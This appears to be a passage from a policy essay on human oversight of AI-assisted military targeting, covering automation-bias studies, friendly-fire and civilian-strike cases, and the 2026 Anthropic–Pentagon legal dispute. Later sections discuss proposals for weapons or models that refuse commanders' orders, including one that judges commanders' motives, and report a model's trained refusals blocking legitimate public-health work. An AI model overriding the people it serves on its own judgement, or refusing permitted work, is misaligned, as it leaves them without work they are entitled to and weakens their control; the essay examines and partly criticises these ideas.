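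The rule assumes that holding fire is safe, which is usually true for an attacker who can try again tomorrow. But if a missile is twenty seconds from a ship, waiting for approval may kill the crew. In that case, Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the weapon fire unless a human vetoes it. The commander with the aircraft in danger is attacking in order to defend someone, so her case has elements of both, and none of these accounts settles whether she may lift the geofence.

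## Whether people working with automated targeting do use their judgement

Human approval makes an attack safer than built-in limits alone only if the person approving might refuse. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever software proposes, since the 1990s, mostly with students and pilots. There is less evidence from war, and governments and journalists dispute much of it.

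### An assistant that people knew was unreliable

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid made mistakes, but that the gauges and the map never did. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

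| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the two rows above it from the total.)

The aid improved the overall score, since the students gained about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed. But on the events that the aid missed, the aided students scored about one and a half standard deviations below the unaided group, which is a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

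They did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time. So warning a crew that its munitions sometimes mistake a weather station for a radar may remove the crew's legal excuse without making anyone look more carefully.

Miller's proposal to give each person a defined duty depends partly on whether people check more when they have to answer for the result, and the findings on this are mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias*, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found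 this only in a later analysis, and it may simply be that careful pilots are also the ones who feel accountable. It is also much easier for an army to assign officers defined duties, as Miller proposes, than to make them feel responsible.

Experience does not reliably prevent over-reliance on automation either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots missed more of the events that the automation failed to report than inexperienced pilots did.

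### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by their features. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the picture was hidden. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the adviser was right.

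Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it would have contradicted about half of their first answers. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they changed nearly half of the answers that the adviser disagreed with.

How often participants deferred to the AI varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge corrects this. The differences are fairly small, however, and the task was hard. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by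 taking advice, so not all of this switching was bias.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

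The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures are shares of all the rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the shares for only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. In those rounds, cadets followed the advice 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4 to 12 and 15 to 21, do not overlap.

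Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about the same as civilians, and conclude that both groups distrusted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The 44 per cent figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

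The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. But the adviser described as tested was right no more often than the one described as untested. A supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could mislead a careful crew in the same way.

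*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants in a simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians and decide whether to kill. When a robot adviser disagreed with them at random, they reversed their identifications and decisions in most cases. The cadets may have done better partly because they could still compare the aircraft with a guide. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, too, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This suggests that the ability to check matters at least as much as willingness to disagree.

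### From the laboratory to combat

Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, these experiments can show what causes deference. They show that an automated aid can make people miss things they would otherwise notice. The West Point study shows that young soldiers can resist bad advice when they have the means to check it. It can't show that their training was the reason, because they also already knew more about AI and did far better in the practice rounds.

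We can't tell from these studies how often a targeting officer will approve a bad strike. The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and a real system that inaccurate would not stay in service for long. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A good targeting system may therefore get less scrutiny than the adviser in the experiment did. The aircraft task also made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and Wood expects more deference when the recommendation comes first.

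Other differences could have the opposite effect. A soldier who might kill someone on her own side has a much stronger reason to check again than a student earning course credit. But she may also be tired or frightened, and she has a commander waiting for an answer. The participants in these studies had nobody to disobey, so the results do not show whether someone who spots an error will dare to stop the attack.

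Another gap in the West Point study is that it measured how often people followed bad advice, but not how often they failed to act because the AI gave no warning. The students Skitka tested made both errors, and in war the second can be more dangerous.

### Two Patriot crews and a cruiser

In 2003 the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 report on the Tornado, the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars such as the Patriot's own. The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to fire, hold fire or keep watching, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

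The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They blamed a combination of factors, including the software's criteria for recognising missiles, the identification equipment, the firing rules, and training that focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe the two Patriot accidents as a chain of human and machine failures. It started with an error in the automated aid, and the army's practice of relying on the automated settings by default made the failures worse.

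The people at the launcher had the authority to hold fire and, it seems, just enough time to wait, but they did not know how their system tended to fail, and the Tornado's crew died. Protection from punishment would hardly have helped, because the people at the launcher thought a missile was coming at them.

A lock that prevented the Patriot from firing without positive proof that the target was an enemy would have saved the Tornado, but it could have led to the Patriot crew's deaths if a real missile had been incoming. A narrower target profile would have been a better limit, if engineers could have written one that excluded a descending jet without also excluding missiles. Since friendly aircraft were returning along known routes, commanders could also have restricted firing along those routes.

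Kahn and colleagues use another accident to warn against the opposite mistake, in which operators use their judgement to override a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. If so, a lock that followed the software would have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because in that case the software was wrong.

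### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli army has used a system called Lavender to help identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

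The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Based on later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably incorrect. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

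If the 10 per cent figure held across a list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the rate applied to the whole list or that the army attacked everyone on it.

The public evidence does not show whose account is correct, and the answer affects which condition was missing. If the officers are right, reviewers lacked time, and perhaps the freedom to use more of it. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders had already made the important decision when they chose how much doubt to tolerate. A longer review would not have helped much then, because an analyst could study a file for ten minutes and still have to approve it under the rules. A fixed minimum level of confidence or a cap on daily strikes might have reduced mistaken attacks, but only if the commanders who accepted the risk could not change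 these limits.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Many other outlets have repeated their account, but this is not independent confirmation.

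The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial satellite pictures that show walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

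NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But judging by the earlier pictures, an image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The officials may have had a poorer picture, or may not have recognised what they were looking at.

American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Citing the Washington Post, it adds that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24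 hours. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen many fixed targets long before.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials say they think the compound was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had scrutinised. Human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the intelligence, and he points out that an internet search would have found the school.

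The officials involved in the inquiry describe several failures. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Earlier cuts had gutted the units responsible for protecting civilians, and those units never reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at US Central Command also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

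These explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People failed to correct the database years earlier, and later reviewers may not have looked for the mistake because they relied on the software. They would then resemble Skitka's students, who missed events when their aid failed to announce them. But this account relies on what officials have said about the staff's expectations, and no published record shows what any particular reviewer saw or thought.

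How the school became a target is also unsettled. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack. It cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's report could be consistent with Albergotti's account, because software can recommend a target that people put on a list years ago. On 23 October 2026, David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then.

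In Minab, the missing conditions were knowledge and time. Someone in American intelligence had noticed the changes to the site, but the people choosing targets did not get the information. Almost no one still had the job of looking for civilians. None of these reports describes a person who objected and was overruled, so we can learn little from them about whether staff had the authority or the protection to refuse.

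The database did not list a school there, so a geofence around protected sites would probably have failed for the same reason as the one around the abandoned hospital in the radar hunt. A limit on the age of information might have worked. If the software had blocked any target without a picture from the past year, somebody would have had to obtain a new one. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, according to a source in a Bloomberg report that the Hindustan Times cites. An age limit would also have delayed lawful strikes, and commanders under orders to attack quickly would have been tempted to switch it off.

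Even good reviewers miss more mistakes when they have more targets to check. Suppose one entry in 200 is wrong and reviewers catch four out of five wrong entries. A list of 1,000 targets would contain five errors, and the reviewers would miss one. At 100 targets a day, they would miss one about every ten days, and somebody could correct the rest of the list after the first disaster.

### When approval makes an attack look legitimate

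Cooper and Petraeus both stress that a person decides. That may be true, but the person may still have had no way to discover the school.

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that human approval can give AI-assisted targeting a legitimacy it does not deserve. The law requires attackers to take care to verify that a target is military, and when a target is ambiguous, they must judge the particular situation. A civilian, for example, loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Software that generates targets searches for patterns in data and presents the result as a finished recommendation. The person who receives it sees the features the software selected and may know little else about the target, so she cannot make the judgement the law requires. Her approval still reassures the public that somebody took care.

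Villar therefore thinks that decision-support software can undermine judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does, while attracting less opposition because it does not look like a "killer robot". She does not call for a ban on AI in war, and she accepts software that only displays information and leaves people to work out what is a lawful target.

Her argument generalises too much about how reviewers work. An army that uses automated recommendations can still give reviewers recent pictures, the original reports and an analyst's telephone number. People also approved targets without properly assessing them before AI. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, for example, could not assess his own target. In Minab, the misleading record came from a database that people maintained.

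Villar is right, though, that a signature is little proof that someone used their judgement. Approval should reassure us only if the approver had access to information that could have changed her mind, and enough time to use it. The automatically drafted legal justifications make this condition harder to meet, because the same software may then supply both the target and the reasons for attacking it. If both rely on the same outdated entry, reading the legal argument carefully will not reveal the mistake.

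The campaign group Article 36 wants a stronger response, and in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* it calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until they have agreed on international rules. It claims that the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", but gives no figures. The best-known evidence for the scant evaluation, the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza, is disputed. The larger number of attacks is better documented, at least for the first day in Iran.

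### What makes people check

Some measures do make people look more carefully. In an experiment with decision-support software for hiring, people who learned about the system's possible errors checked its output more thoroughly, while reminding people of their responsibility made no difference. Other research has found that seeing automation fail affects people more strongly than seeing it work. A crew with loitering munitions would therefore probably benefit more from practising with false matches than from reading an error rate in a manual.

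In another experiment by Skitka's group, pairs missed events and followed wrong instructions about as often as people working alone. Requiring two people to turn keys before a launch may therefore not add a second judgement if both are looking at the same screen. Training on automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed, but not the number of events they missed.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training, design and organisational processes. They cite a review which found that the most effective design measures get users to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely. This complicates Amoroso and Tamburrini's demand that a weapon's display explain its reasons, because a plausible explanation may discourage a busy operator from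 checking.

Displays can also present evidence instead of conclusions. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that no algorithm can account for every condition, so its suggestions may be wrong in situations its designers did not foresee. A reviewer could look at dated pictures of a site and write down what she thinks it is before the software shows its classification. If she and the software disagree, another person with a different source of information could check. This would not catch a mistake that she and the software had both taken from the same old picture, but it would keep the software's classification from influencing her first impression.

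Checks like these need people, and armies buy targeting software partly to reduce the number of people they need. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq War. If two people each spent ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets, the work would take about 333 person-hours. Finishing it in a day, with nobody working more than 12 hours, would require 28 reviewers, more than the whole team of about 20.

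## Whether the machine or its supplier should be able to refuse

An army that employs fewer people to check targets also has fewer who might object to one. Some lawyers would therefore let the machine refuse to carry out an unlawful attack. Others look to the company that supplies it to refuse. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model in fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court late that year.

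### A machine that declines an order

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard argue that the law may one day oblige commanders to use "embodied AI", by which they mean a future system that can refuse an order to use force. They distinguish it from an autonomous weapon, which can choose to use force by itself once someone has activated it. Embodied AI might be a missile, an unarmed scout or a humanoid robot in a special forces team.

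Their argument starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which covers precautions in attack:

1. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as is feasible. These duties are customary law too, so they bind the United States, which has not joined the protocol.
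2. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations.
3. Suppose a commander has a weapon that can check its target again just before impact, and using it would cost her no military advantage. If she picks another weapon that harms more civilians, she breaches her duty.
4. A machine that can make this extra check must also be able to say no. Grimal and Pollard compare it to a team on the ground that finds the situation plainly different from what the planners imagined.
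5. Commanders must therefore respect the machine's refusal.

One of their examples is a missile that withdraws or destroys itself if it finds its target beside a hospital. In the radar hunt, a munition might recognise ambulances outside the school and break off its dive, even though its map shows no hospital there.

The third step is fairly convincing, and Grimal and Pollard accept a sensible exception for a commander who has only a few such weapons and needs them elsewhere. The last two steps are weaker. Article 57 places its duties on people, and a person can act on the machine's check if the machine reports what it found and waits for an answer. The commander may have information the machine lacks, for example that the hospital moved out yesterday. The machine needs to refuse by itself only when nobody can reach it or there is no time to ask.

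Under Grimal and Pollard's "robot rules of engagement", several programs would each make one determination, and the machine would refuse even a lawful order if it detected a human flaw behind it, such as revenge or self-preservation. American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, so the machine could refuse orders that they must obey. It would also have to infer the motives behind orders, and an order given in anger can still be the right one.

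They compare their machine to the anti-stall system in an aircraft, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. People who rely on a machine to catch their errors also need a way to correct it when it malfunctions.

### Obedient machines and reluctant soldiers

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make a broader argument, mainly about government rather than war. They expect companies to build AI agents, software that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Officials might let such agents hack into protected systems, operate military drones or even give commands to soldiers. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require agents in powerful posts to refuse illegal actions, and to exclude from those posts any agent that has not been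 shown to meet this standard. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the central legal innovation is giving agents duties without making them legal persons.

Programmers had to write each constraint in Arkin's ethical governor in logical form. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant statute and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

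An "AI henchman" is an agent loyal only to its boss. It obeys the law only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble. A human official has further reasons to hesitate, including the fear of going to prison himself. A head of state who wants to become a dictator has to persuade soldiers, police and civil servants to go along, and some of them may refuse. He would not need to persuade them if he could replace them with AI henchmen.

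Suppose a ruler orders 20 crews to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each crew independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 88 per cent. One refusal won't stop the other 19 crews, but it may make them reconsider. Copies of the same program don't decide independently, so if one of 20 copies obeys, the rest probably will too. But if engineers have built the program to refuse such an order and it works, all 20 copies will refuse, which no human army could guarantee.

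Someone still has to tell the machine what the law is. An agent that accepts the government's legal opinions would presumably have fired on the suspected drug boats in 2025, since the Justice Department had justified those strikes. An agent that forms its own opinion might have refused, but then the legal judgment a company had trained into it would have overridden that of the government's lawyers. Human soldiers face the same uncertainty about the law, but they do not all learn it from one supplier.

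O'Keefe and colleagues also consider keeping AI agents out of government altogether. They are sceptical, partly because competent agents could bring citizens considerable benefits, but they take no strong position on when a ban would be right. Benefits such as faster tax processing are a poor reason to give agents control of weapons, so banning agents from that role is easier to defend.

### Withholding force but never starting it

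A machine that cannot disobey will carry out a crime if its commander orders one. But giving it the ability to refuse would reduce the human control that people who worry about autonomous weapons want to preserve.

One possible solution is to let the machine withhold force but never initiate it. Grimal and Pollard's distinction between embodied AI and autonomous weapons lends some support to this approach. A mistaken refusal seems less dangerous than a mistaken attack, because after a refusal the commander can usually try something else.

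The first case is a strike on civilians. The commander knows that the patients are in the school, but she is angry about her losses and orders the munition to dive at a radar beside it. The munition detects the ambulances and refuses. If the refusal is right, it saves the patients. If the ambulances are decoys, she misses a radar that she can attack the next day. The refusal helps only if she can't cancel it alone, so an override should require someone outside her chain of command, such as a lawyer who has seen the new report.

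Suppose a missile is fifteen seconds from a ship, and the software of the ship's defensive gun mistakes it for an airliner and withholds fire. The crew has no time to consult a lawyer, and the missile hits the ship. Sailors die because of the machine's mistake, even though it never initiated an attack.

The effect of a machine's veto depends heavily on the setting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the veto stops 90 per cent of wrongful shots and 2 per cent of rightful ones.

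| Per 1,000 shots that people order | Wrongful shots | Wrongful shots stopped | Rightful shots stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on land | 10 | 9 | about 20 |
| A ship's defence against missiles | 1 | 0.9 | about 20 |

On land, the army delays or loses about 20 strikes and avoids nine wrongful ones, which is worthwhile if the targets can wait. At sea, the veto lets about 20 missiles get past the gun and prevents roughly one wrongful shot. That shot could destroy an airliner, like the one the Vincennes shot down, so a warning is still worth having, but a sailor should be able to override the veto immediately.

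The rule "withhold but never start" therefore works for most planned attacks but fails for urgent defence. It also weakens the dilemma, because a munition that disobeys its commander by refusing to strike the school is following a rule that other people made beforehand and can change. The commander has less control over it, but it remains under human control. This reasoning doesn't apply to a machine that refuses because it has drawn its own conclusions about the commander's motives.

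### Three ways a supplier can restrict a model

A company that sells an AI model to an army can restrict the model's use through the contract, the model's training, or where and how the model runs.

| Restriction | Example | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer agrees not to use the model in autonomous weapons | People: the customer keeps its word, or the supplier finds out and objects |
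| Trained refusal | The model declines certain requests, whoever makes them | The model's training, which makes this a built-in limit |
| Limit on deployment | The model runs only in a data centre and not on a weapon | A built-in limit if hardware or networks enforce it, otherwise people |

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The commercial version also has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't change what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

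The third layer is a usage policy. The policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one. For example, it allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the military used Claude.

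The restriction on autonomous weapons was therefore a fairly weak social condition. It was more like the order not to strike near the hospital than like the geofence, except that whoever imposed the restriction could not see whether anyone obeyed it.

Trained refusals hold regardless of what the customer promises, but they are less exact than a geofence because training shapes a model's tendencies rather than setting a precise boundary. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. A ship's crew under attack could not wait for a fix the way a public health agency could.

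Limits on deployment can be firmer. A model that runs only in a distant data centre cannot steer a munition when jamming has cut the link. But once a supplier has installed its model on the customer's own systems, it may have no further control over it. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model that the military had deployed. Anthropic could only supply a new model, which the military and its cloud providers would test first.

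### What the Pentagon and Anthropic asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

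Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he said that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. The company also told the court that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

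Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

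Two days later Amodei replied publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

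Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, made the veto accusation more specific. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the use of Claude in that operation.

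A company that has to approve exceptions during an operation is a much greater problem for a commander than one whose restrictions she knows in advance. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the Pentagon had a reasonable objection to the offer of exceptions by telephone. But it could have rejected that offer and kept the fixed restriction, or bought another model.

### Two courts with different answers

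Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In California it challenged the directives of 27 February and a designation under a defence procurement statute. In Washington it challenged a second determination, of 3 March, under a separate section of federal procurement law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports.

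On 27 August Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but by the time of the ruling it had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Anthropic welcomed the decision and said it wanted to keep working with the government on national security.

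The Washington appeals court reached a different result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the determination, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

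On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's finding that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a model that refused tasks it considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not let the government blacklist a company for openly enforcing its own limits.

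In the two courts' rulings, Lin emphasised that the disputed limits existed only in a contract and that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, while Katsas emphasised what Anthropic could train into the next one. A supplier that wants its restrictions to hold has reason to build them into its models, but under the Washington ruling, its ability to do so can help justify excluding it from military work.

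Lin's ruling and the exclusion that the Washington court upheld both still stand. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the Washington ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### Other suppliers and their staff

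In a January memorandum, Hegseth required the "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts, so a supplier that signed a standard contract afterwards accepted the term Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon at about the time Hegseth broke with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that later leaked.

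Amodei runs a competing company, so his description is weak evidence. The layer is a built-in limit, and could be stronger than Anthropic's clause, if it reliably stops the model from serving certain uses and the Pentagon cannot switch it off. It adds little if it only records what users do or if the Pentagon can have it removed. Its value also depends on independent tests.

One supplier's refusal rarely prevents a military use of AI, because an army choosing among suppliers needs only one to agree. This differs from a launcher that needs two people to turn keys, where either person can stop the launch by refusing. If five companies could do the job and each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five would refuse about 3 per cent of the time. A lone refusal can still delay a project and alert the public to it.

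Employees can refuse too. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and some resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse, but other companies continued the work. Palantir's Maven Smart System later helped American planners choose targets in Iran.

An engineer who refuses usually risks her job, while a soldier may face a military court. But the engineer decides months or years before an attack, when she knows nothing about the particular target. She is more useful as a witness to how the software fails, if someone with authority over its use will listen. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces. They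 were backing a competitor's refusal rather than refusing to do military work themselves.

### Should a company be able to say no to a government?

Part of the case against Anthropic is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide on lawful uses of force, because voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but not the head of a software company. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position. He says that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical tool "reserves control over lawful military uses". An army with a dozen such suppliers might have to consult a dozen usage policies before an operation.

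In Anthropic's favor, a company does not have to sell everything it could make, and it may know better than its customer how a model fails. If its engineers think a model will mistake civilians for soldiers, the company has good reason not to supply it for autonomous killing, even if the customer is willing to take the risk. Selling it anyway would make the company partly responsible for deaths it expected.

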